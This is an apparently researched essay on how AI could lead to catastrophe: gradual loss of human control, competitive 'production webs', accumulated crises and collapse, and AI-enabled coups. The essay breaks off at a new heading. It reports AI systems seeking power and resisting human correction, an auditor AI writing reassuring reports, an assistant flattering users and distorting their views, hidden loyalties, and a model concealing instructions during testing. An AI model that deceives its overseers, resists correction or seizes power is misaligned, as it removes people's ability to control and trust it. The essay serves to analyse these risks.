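In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano rejects the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. His first story starts by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether she would bring about the society he wants. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone helping Bob decide can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good, so they have to understand what they are doing and why it should help.

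Reported crimes are easier to count than prevented crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to count than real control over resources. Institutions already favour whatever they can count. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that raise a score, but it helps much less with goals that have no score.

People would therefore use measurable goals as proxies for what they care about. This works as long as the easiest way to raise the score is to do the real thing. Christiano expects that to change as the search becomes more powerful. A police force that aims to reduce complaints could start by preventing crime, but eventually do better by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies that aim for profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers convince investors who try to use their profits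 to influence the world that they are succeeding.

In this story, people fix these problems for a while by noticing them, choosing better measures and restricting the worst abuses. This stops working as the economy becomes more complex, because people can no longer tell without help whether a proxy has failed. They give that job to AI systems too, but those systems also learn by trial and error, so they need a measurable goal of their own, which can be flawed in the same way. An automated auditor, for example, might learn to write reports that reassure its readers.

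Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people do get richer for a while, and experts can reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Populist movements demand reform, but their demands are poorly targeted. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually, humans have no real ability to influence where society goes, and their values are one force among many.

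### Does the first story involve power-seeking?

DeepMind's safety team found the essay ambiguous about whether its AI systems seek power. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Christiano's later comments suggest he imagined they did. The team still analysed a version without power-seeking, because many people think of the story that way and because it differs most from other threat models. Christiano's second story, in which systems turn on people during a crisis, explicitly involves power-seeking.

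In the essay, Christiano writes that millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals would collectively oppose large attempts at reform. This could mean that AI systems would do so deliberately, to protect their positions, or that each company and agency would resist any change that lowered its score. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he describes something closer to deliberate opposition. He compares the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all the work. Together they would be much more powerful than humans, and most of them wouldn't want humans to reverse the change.

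The reviewers found it less believable that people would fail to solve the problem if nothing were trying to stop them. Change would be gradual, so people might keep finding acceptable proxies, and AI could improve human reasoning as well as outpace it. If the AI systems resist, correction is much harder, but the scenario becomes a slow takeover, which depends on the disputed claim that training produces power-seeking. Gradual loss of control without a takeover therefore requires something other than AI resistance to prevent correction, and Critch suggests competition.

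### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the main one, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind, while the most automated ones trade more and more with one another. These include builders, suppliers of materials and factories where robots can make almost anything. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the web's human workers, who receive generous payouts.

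Consumers do well at first because the web of companies sells them many cheap goods. This also protects the companies from competition law, which is concerned with harm to consumers, because there doesn't seem to be any. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

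People eventually realize that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. Production continues until it uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details but not the ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose influence. A much faster version takes about two years.

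He calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group arrives no matter who is in front.

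Replacing a single firm in the production web changes little for the same reason. If a government closes the firm that is using up the most farmland, customers still want cheap goods, so its rivals expand to fill the orders. If the owners instead give the firm an AI that leaves the farmland alone, its costs rise and it loses the same orders. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop. It works rather like a thermostat, which brings a room back to the same temperature after someone opens a window.

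A rule that bound every firm would be more effective, because no firm would lose business by obeying it. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction, and thinks both are arguably necessary. He doesn't consider all RAAPs harmful. Companies could compete to provide good regulation, for instance, and the process might then protect society even if individual regulators failed.

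According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, some commenters thought these failures would no longer be an existential risk if each AI system reliably did what its operator wanted. They argued that an aligned firm could be fully automated and highly productive, and its shareholders could spend the profits on whatever they valued, presumably including breathable air. Critch replied that the central problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, so people have to solve both cooperation and alignment.

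The oxygen example shows why cooperation might still fail. A firm's owners keep all the profit from their own production but share the damage with everyone else. Each owner could have a perfectly obedient AI and still prefer that the others cut back instead. But preventing such damage is a major purpose of government, and few voters would give up breathable air for cheap goods. Alignment would therefore remove much of the danger in Critch's story, unless governments had also stopped responding to people.

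Humans might gradually lose control if AI systems acquired political rights. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), unionized robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They become the world's main producers and consumers, stock markets rise and fall with industries in which robots serve other robots, and human voters become a minority. A country could avoid this outcome by refusing robots the vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose political influence without AI systems gaining political rights.

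### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. If machines can replace people in all of these systems, growth no longer depends on whether people flourish. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

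The economy is the simplest case. Most people get their share of what it produces by working, and they can bargain for more because employers need them. AI could take over the work and then the decisions about investment and production. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how dependence on AI reinforces itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company with human managers needs still more AI to keep up with its rivals. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take charge again.

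*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models the economic part formally. It defines human economic power, P, as the share of all labour income that goes to humans. If L is the amount of human labour, w the human wage, A the amount of AI labour and v the payment for each unit of it, then

P = wL / (wL + vA).

The model also assumes that the human wage, w, falls exponentially as the amount of AI labour, A, grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 units of human labour with a starting wage of 1, that AI labour always earns 1 per unit, and that every additional 100 units of AI labour halve the human wage. People then receive a third of labour income when there are 100 units of AI labour, and 4 percent when there are 300.

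The model shows how quickly the share of labour income could fall, but the collapse follows directly from its assumption about wages, so it isn't evidence that wages will behave this way. The share of labour income is also a poor measure of influence. Pensioners earn no wages, yet governments work hard to please them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to receive one themselves, and a society that needed nobody's work would have no such workers.

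States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that taxes AI instead of workers to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has little incentive to look after its citizens. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for extensive public services, but ordinary people in both countries have little say in how they are governed. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose political influence than that their living standards would fall. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions that already work may survive. However, Norway has always needed its workers, and a state that relied on AI might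 not.

A government that ignores its citizens today risks revolt, because soldiers and police may refuse to act against a crowd. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to prevent a revolution. The state they foresee is effective and bureaucratic but gives people no working means of democratic participation.

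Culture has always depended on people to produce and pass on stories, customs and political ideas, which limits how far it can drift from what they find worthwhile. As AI produces more of these, which ones spread might depend less on people's judgement and more on how well they exploit people's weaknesses.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early evidence about individuals. It searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for those that risked distorting users' view of reality, leading them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or getting them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were substantially more common in areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal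 messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

The risk became more common over time, and users rated conversations higher when the risk was greater. This is Christiano's problem on a small scale, because approval is easy to measure and training an assistant on it could make the assistant worse for its users. But the study measured the potential for harm in individual conversations, so it is weak evidence about whether whole societies are losing influence.

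Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems would make one another worse. If a government tried to protect human jobs, for example, companies that profit from replacing workers would have a reason to lobby against the protections, and more money to do it with. They could also pay for media that made replacing workers seem natural or inevitable. If they succeeded, the state would come to rely on taxes from AI and have less reason to protect workers the next time. The usual remedy for a failure in one system is pressure from another, but all three would be changing in the same direction.

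They call the result existential because they expect people to lose influence globally and permanently. People would no longer have work to withhold, a government that needed their support or a culture that reflected their interests, so they could not recover their position. At the extreme, according to Jedlička, the paper likens people to "cattle in an industrial farm".

Human extinction could follow. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a largely supportive commentary, predicts that people will lose control of real resources and then disappear, because at every level those who hand over more control to AI outcompete those who hand over less. In the pathway that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws from a similar scenario, people who have lost their jobs can't afford what they need to survive. A government could prevent that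 by paying everyone an income, so this route to extinction also depends on the political part of the argument being right.

One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wished it had more concrete scenarios and more explicit empirical claims, like those it makes about rentier states. This is a serious gap. The historical comparisons cover only parts of the argument, because many workers have lost their bargaining power but no society has yet stopped needing nearly all of its people.

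### Would people notice and correct the drift?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most obvious objection, which is that people who lose influence gradually can deal with each problem as it appears, whereas in a takeover or a coup it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is apparent. The paper's guess is that catastrophes of this gradual kind are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or catastrophe from misaligned AI.

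Aligned AI strengthens the objection. People could ask a capable, honest AI whether a new policy would reduce their influence, and how to prevent that. They could tax automated companies or buy shares in them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form through which the law could hold AI agents liable, and considers whether this would speed up disempowerment. It argues that the remedies are mostly political, because humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

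Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, since people who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their economies and armies. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. A country that automates alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each country does better by automating, whatever the other does. An honest adviser would have to tell either government this, and both countries would end up with 1 instead of 3.

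An enforceable treaty would solve the problem, and the same advisers could help to negotiate and monitor one. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI's help in reaching agreements will grow faster than the reward it adds for breaking them. Neither side has much evidence on this. The numbers in the example also depend on a large advantage from automating when others do not, which might not exist if human oversight takes little time or money.

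Another difficulty is that "aligned" usually means that an AI does what its developer or user wants. An AI that serves a company's board will help the company replace workers and lobby against restrictions if the board asks it to. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, at least in one sense of the word, would solve the problem. Corrigible AI systems let people correct them and, in stronger versions, actively help them do it. That would help in Christiano's first story, in which people can no longer tell what has gone wrong. It would help less against competition, because a board that understands its AI perfectly may still prefer not to slow down.

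Similarly, elections protect people only if voters can tell what governments are doing and officials carry out the voters' decisions. Christiano expects some legislation to be good mainly at appearing to solve problems. In his story about power-seeking systems, he also imagines leaders finding that automated bureaucracies and armies no longer obey them. If AI systems are obedient and reasonably honest, voting is a much stronger safeguard than the gradual models imply.

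Jedlička argues that the scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as public resistance. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters destroyed threshing machines. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters' campaign for rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

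He also doubts that AI will spread uniformly. The European Union has strong worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so both may limit the disruption in ways the United States doesn't. This is a good objection to the idea that human control would decline smoothly worldwide, but it matters less if countries that hold back fall behind the others, as they do in both Christiano's and Critch's stories.

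The historical examples are less reassuring than Jedlička's general point. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. So people would be most able to resist early on, when the harm was still small and hardest to agree about. The token-tax proposal therefore recommends that governments pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

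Jedlička also acknowledges that resistance could end badly, in a lasting conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from that expectation as well as from the technology itself.

### Bad outcomes that may not be existential

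Even if nobody corrects the drift, the result might not be an existential catastrophe. DeepMind's reviewers observed that the society in Christiano's first story may not be much worse than a familiar one in which shareholders and corrupt officials have most of the influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake.

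Carlsmith's claim covers only disempowerment that nobody chose. In the gradual models, people agree to each step but never to the result, and Carlsmith found this kind of case hard to classify when Garfinkel raised it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but a low score describes only the situation at the time. Surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost, forever, every realistic means of restoring their influence. A country whose ministries rely entirely on AI might score close to 0, but the loss wouldn't be permanent if its citizens could still vote to replace the systems and find people able to do the work. The paper acknowledges that any such score involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter, and that a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed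 among people.

Critch's story largely avoids this objection because everyone dies, but he has to explain why people would let companies destroy the air and water. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require anything so drastic, so it is easier to believe but less clearly an existential catastrophe.

Under Greaves's definition, the dispute is about how much of the future's expected value would remain after humans lost control. In the earlier example, an event counted as an existential catastrophe if it cut that value from 100 to below 20. Suppose humanity survives in comfort but permanently loses control. Someone who thinks most of the future's value depends on what free people would go on to achieve might give this outcome a value of 5, which makes it an existential catastrophe. Someone who mainly values comfortable lives, or expects the AI systems to build something good, might give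 it 50, which is too high to count as one. The two could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact about how people lost control. The superforecasters may have disagreed with Carlsmith about his sixth premise for this kind of reason.

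## Accumulated crises that end in collapse

AI could cause a catastrophe by making institutions fail. Society might cope with deepfakes, cyberattacks or job losses separately, but together they could leave it too fragile to survive the next shock. When people gradually lose control, by contrast, institutions may keep working smoothly, perhaps better than before.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

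*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh's main example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence that takes over the world's resources because its goal is to make paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

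Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, and Kasirzadeh takes this as typical of the conventional view. But her accumulative catastrophe also has a decisive moment, when the trigger arrives. The difference is that the same trigger would have been an ordinary disaster in a healthier society.

Her distinction matters because researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones such as surveillance, discrimination and unemployment. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2023 interview that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If social harms can build up into a collapse, people who work on them are also working on existential risk.

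### How small failures spread

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. She treats the economy, politics and the military as connected subsystems and follows a disturbance through them. The disturbance starts small, such as with a software bug in one AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. Its effects grow when other systems build on the faulty output or when feedback loops amplify them. At some threshold, one more small push suddenly changes the state of the whole system.

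One of her loops is political. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, weakening democracy each time.

A simple formula, which isn't Kasirzadeh's, shows why a loss of resilience can go unnoticed. Suppose a shock does an initial amount of damage d, and each trip around the loop does r times as much damage as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total is

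d + rd + r²d + … = d / (1 − r).

The total damage is twice the initial damage when r is 0.5 and ten times the initial damage when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the damage grows without limit unless something outside the loop stops it. Between shocks, a society with an r of 0.9 might look much like one with an r of 0.5.

Spare capacity and alternative methods keep r low. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warns that farmers who rely too heavily on one technology become less resilient. Farmers are safer with a variety of crops, techniques and tools. An AI system that helped every farm adopt the most productive method could raise harvests in normal years but make bad years much worse.

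In Kasirzadeh's decisive case, a superintelligence is the only source of disturbance and can reach nearly every subsystem. Acquiring computing power makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing limits this growth. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few subsystems, and the danger comes from how these disturbances combine. Society may partly recover between shocks, but it becomes more fragile over time.

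### The perfect storm scenario

Kasirzadeh sets her illustration in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it "perfect storm MISTER", after the threats it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, so people censor themselves. Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy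 has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Small errors in AI systems become serious in the upheaval, and failures spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts escalate into larger wars.

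The scenario shows how harms that different specialists study could make one another worse. Kasirzadeh says elsewhere that the trigger could be modest, but the one in this scenario, a simultaneous attack on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The wars at the end may also do much of the damage, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse results from the accumulated harm. She says recovery would be extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she doesn't explain what would stop survivors from rebuilding.

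Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops, like those in the gradual models, only reinforce the danger. People who saw society becoming fragile would presumably try to do something about it. However, one of his own examples shows that their reactions could also make things worse. If customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expected a collapse might hoard food or stop cooperating with the authorities, and so help cause it.

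Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could monitor how harms combine and look for early signs of instability. She acknowledges that researchers still need to simulate these processes and find the dangerous thresholds. Until they do, almost any series of harmful events could look like the start of an accumulative catastrophe.

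### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises that together do more harm than they would separately. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of harm on its own and an epidemic would do 20. If both happened at once and did 60 units of harm because patients couldn't get treatment, the interaction would account for the extra 30.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause a polycrisis that ends in existential catastrophe. He considers this plausible enough to investigate but doesn't claim that it is likely, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He assumes that, at first, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has insatiable goals like the paperclip maximizer's.

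Bales's argument has three parts: AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact to make things much worse, and the result is severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. To show how they interact, he looks for harms that would leave society less able to deal with problems of any kind.

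Inequality is one of these crises. Bales, drawing on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, describes people who want to join the elite but see no way in, and who try to overthrow that elite with the support of an alienated public. The conflict weakens the state. Meanwhile, the rich can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

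Responding to crises uses up money, staff and attention. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. If AI caused frequent disasters of that size, institutions could become overloaded and people could lose hope of fixing anything.

Kasirzadeh's model ends in the collapse of civilization, but none of Bales's three main routes to catastrophe requires it. Two of them don't need an AI that seeks power. In one, a small group with better access to AI could gain extreme and lasting power because weakened institutions failed to stop it. In the other, the crises would make gradual disempowerment more likely by leaving people less able to notice and reverse their loss of control.

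The third route is a takeover, which Bales thinks a polycrisis would make easier because AI systems might already hold a great deal of power and society would struggle to organise a defence. An AI could then succeed with less ability, and a less ambitious system might try because the attempt would be less risky. So someone who doubts that AI could defeat a healthy society might still worry that it could defeat a weakened one.

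Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. He acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. His model therefore explains how a polycrisis could become existential but gives little idea of how likely this is.

### How collapse differs from disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes because people could permanently lose their influence and still be prosperous. For example, if AI ran a country's electricity grid and people gradually lost control of it, the grid might never fail, but they would have no say in who gets the electricity. If society collapsed, the grid would fail and nobody could restart it.

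Giving AI more control over the power grid might prevent blackouts and so reduce the risk of collapse, but it would also make people more dependent on AI. Training engineers to run the grid by hand would help with both the risk and the dependence, but it would cost money and might never seem necessary.

A severe collapse could end human disempowerment by AI, because AI depends on data centres, which need electricity. But a long series of smaller crises could make disempowerment more likely, if governments gave AI emergency powers and never took them back.

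### Would civilization recover?

A collapse is existential only if it permanently destroys humanity's potential, and past civilizations have collapsed without doing so. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread across the world, but not to expect it to be permanent. The world recovered from most of Covid's disruption within a few years.

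*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse must explain separately why people couldn't recover from it. This is hard to do, because recovery only has to restore enough for people to have a worthwhile future, even if today's institutions or technologies never return.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers three disasters and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

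| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including power, industrial agriculture and government, for more than six months. She doubts that the first disaster would cause a collapse, because four billion people could probably keep these systems running somewhere. Lewis Dartnell, who helped supervise her research, and others think a collapse would be likely. People who agree with him often argue, as Kasirzadeh does, that modern systems are interconnected and fragile.

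If civilization did collapse, Rodriguez expects leftover food and supplies to keep some people alive for between one and ten years while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already. The survivors would also be scattered, so a drought or an outbreak that killed one group might not affect the others. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

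0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000.

The result depends on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez notes. If there were a 10 percent chance of a climate so hostile that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 10 percent however many groups there were. But most dangers vary from place to place. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she considers whether survivors might fight until they had used up the resources they needed to restart agriculture. She thinks it would be bizarre for this to happen everywhere, and a single group of about 300 people could be enough to rebuild the species.

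Even if some people survived a collapse, their descendants could remain hunter-gatherers until a later disaster killed them. Rodriguez examined this possibility in a separate draft on technological stagnation. She expects people to reinvent agriculture if the climate allows, because it began independently in several places after the last ice age. The industrial revolution, however, happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to having one, while others think Britain had a rare combination of advantages, including coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

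Survivors would have fewer easily accessible natural resources than their ancestors had, but they would also have books, engines and scrap metal. Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take somewhere between 100 and 33,000 years. To turn this into a probability, she assumes that only a natural catastrophe could stop the recovery, with a chance of one in 870,000 each year. If recovery takes T years, the chance of surviving long enough is

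(1 − 1/870,000)ᵀ.

This gives a 99.99 percent chance for a recovery that takes 100 years and about 96 percent for one that takes 33,000, close to the 97 to 99.99 percent she reports. Even a recovery that took 200,000 years would have a 79 percent chance.

These high figures follow largely from the assumption that people always recover if they live long enough. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder.

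A society could also regain its technology without regaining its potential, because it might have much worse values than ours or might collapse again. If each recovery had a 97 percent chance of success and civilization collapsed 20 times, the chance of recovering every time would be 54 percent.

The case for recovery is still stronger than the case that a collapse like the one Kasirzadeh describes would be permanent. The disaster in her scenario spreads through electricity, markets and communications, so it should weaken considerably once these stop working. Weapons that kept killing people after a collapse would be a much greater obstacle to recovery.

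### A separate pathway or a weaker society?

Even if civilization would probably recover from a collapse, accumulated harm could make other catastrophes more likely. In a footnote, Bales suggests that a society with less capacity to respond would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose a terrible pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening this century. If a healthy society had a 0.1 percent chance of never recovering from it and a weakened one had a 2 percent chance, the weakening would raise the existential risk from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. Most of that risk would be due to AI, even if the pandemic had a natural origin.

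Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. The evidence on recovery is a reason to consider it less plausible, at least for a version that ends in collapse. That evidence doesn't count against Bales's routes, which could do permanent harm while civilization continued.

Whether accumulation is a separate pathway matters less for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, to prevent decisive catastrophes. To prevent accumulative ones, she wants regulators in different sectors to share information about how harms are combining. That sharing would be useful even if the weakened society eventually fell to a takeover or a pandemic.

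Other writers use "accumulative" more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts concentrated power, value lock-in and enfeeblement as accumulative risks, none of which has to end in collapse. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's idea to declining shared prosperity and impaired learning. It expects these to increase polarization and says they could eventually lead to catastrophe, but it compares them with the industrial revolution, an upheaval that industrial societies survived. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term for harms that build up through everyday use, which it treats as a different kind of problem from existential risk.

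In these broader senses, "accumulative" describes how harm builds up without specifying the outcome. Kasirzadeh's definition is narrower, and she allows that there may be pathways besides her two. Gradual disempowerment seems to be one, since it is as slow as an accumulative catastrophe but needs neither a triggering event nor a collapse.

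## Seizure of power by a small group using AI

In one of Bales's routes to catastrophe, a small group uses AI to take lasting power after a series of crises has weakened the institutions that would normally stop it. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or just one, seize control of a state even when its institutions are strong, as in an established democracy. This does not require a power-seeking AI system. The plotters could be generals, the leaders of an AI company, or an elected president who refuses to leave.

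### Why rulers have needed other people

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and police to arrest opponents, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this need for cooperation is an important safeguard, and that AI could remove it by doing these people's work.

Established dictators have the same problem. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), which summarises a Foreign Affairs article co-written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. The general who wins wars is also best placed to start a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. AI could let them watch their subordinates more closely or do without them. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova walked onto a state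 news broadcast with an anti-war sign. The head of the state broadcaster RT has since said that some of the network's presenters don't exist, and that one advantage is that they won't get arrested.

Power is very unequal today, but many people and institutions still hold some of it. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies. To control the world permanently, a group would need far more power than anyone has now.

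### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups* identifies three risk factors, one of which is that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Heads of state and military commanders are the main concern because they already have the authority to decide which systems the state uses. Some governments plan to replace staff on a large scale. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Automating clerical work removes people who might delay or leak an illegal order, though it doesn't give anyone military force.

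Secret loyalty is another risk factor. A system might seem to serve the whole government while really serving whoever arranged its training, such as an executive at the company that built it. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. In Anthropic's January 2024 experiment, a model hid secret instructions during testing. This suggests that ordinary tests could miss a secret loyalty, though it is not evidence that anyone has built a system with one.

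Finally, a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, weapons research and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could use its internal AI systems to acquire abilities normally associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis, without any democratic checks. It also describes an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations. Even if the company tightly controlled its system, an insider or outsider might steal it.

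Exclusive access matters more if progress accelerates, because even a short lead can then become a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that this is true even if everyone is on the same growth path. Suppose one group reaches every level of capability three months before its rival. If capability doubles each year, the leader is always 19 percent ahead. But suppose growth keeps speeding up, so that the rival's capability at time t is 1/(T − t), where T is some future date. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the rival's, is then

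(T − t) / (T − t − 0.25),

with time in years. When T is two and a half years away, the leader is 11 percent ahead. When T is six months away, the leader is twice as capable, and when it is 0.3 years away, six times. No real process can follow this curve all the way to T, but the gap widens for as long as it does.

Evidence from current systems concerns repression more than coups. A 2026 study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, summarised in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026), examined six AI systems used for mass surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information. Some, including a network of number-plate cameras, were in democracies. The study describes how such systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, reduce their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. This supports the claim that AI makes control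 cheaper, but people still have to act on what a surveillance network finds.

### When obedience is the danger

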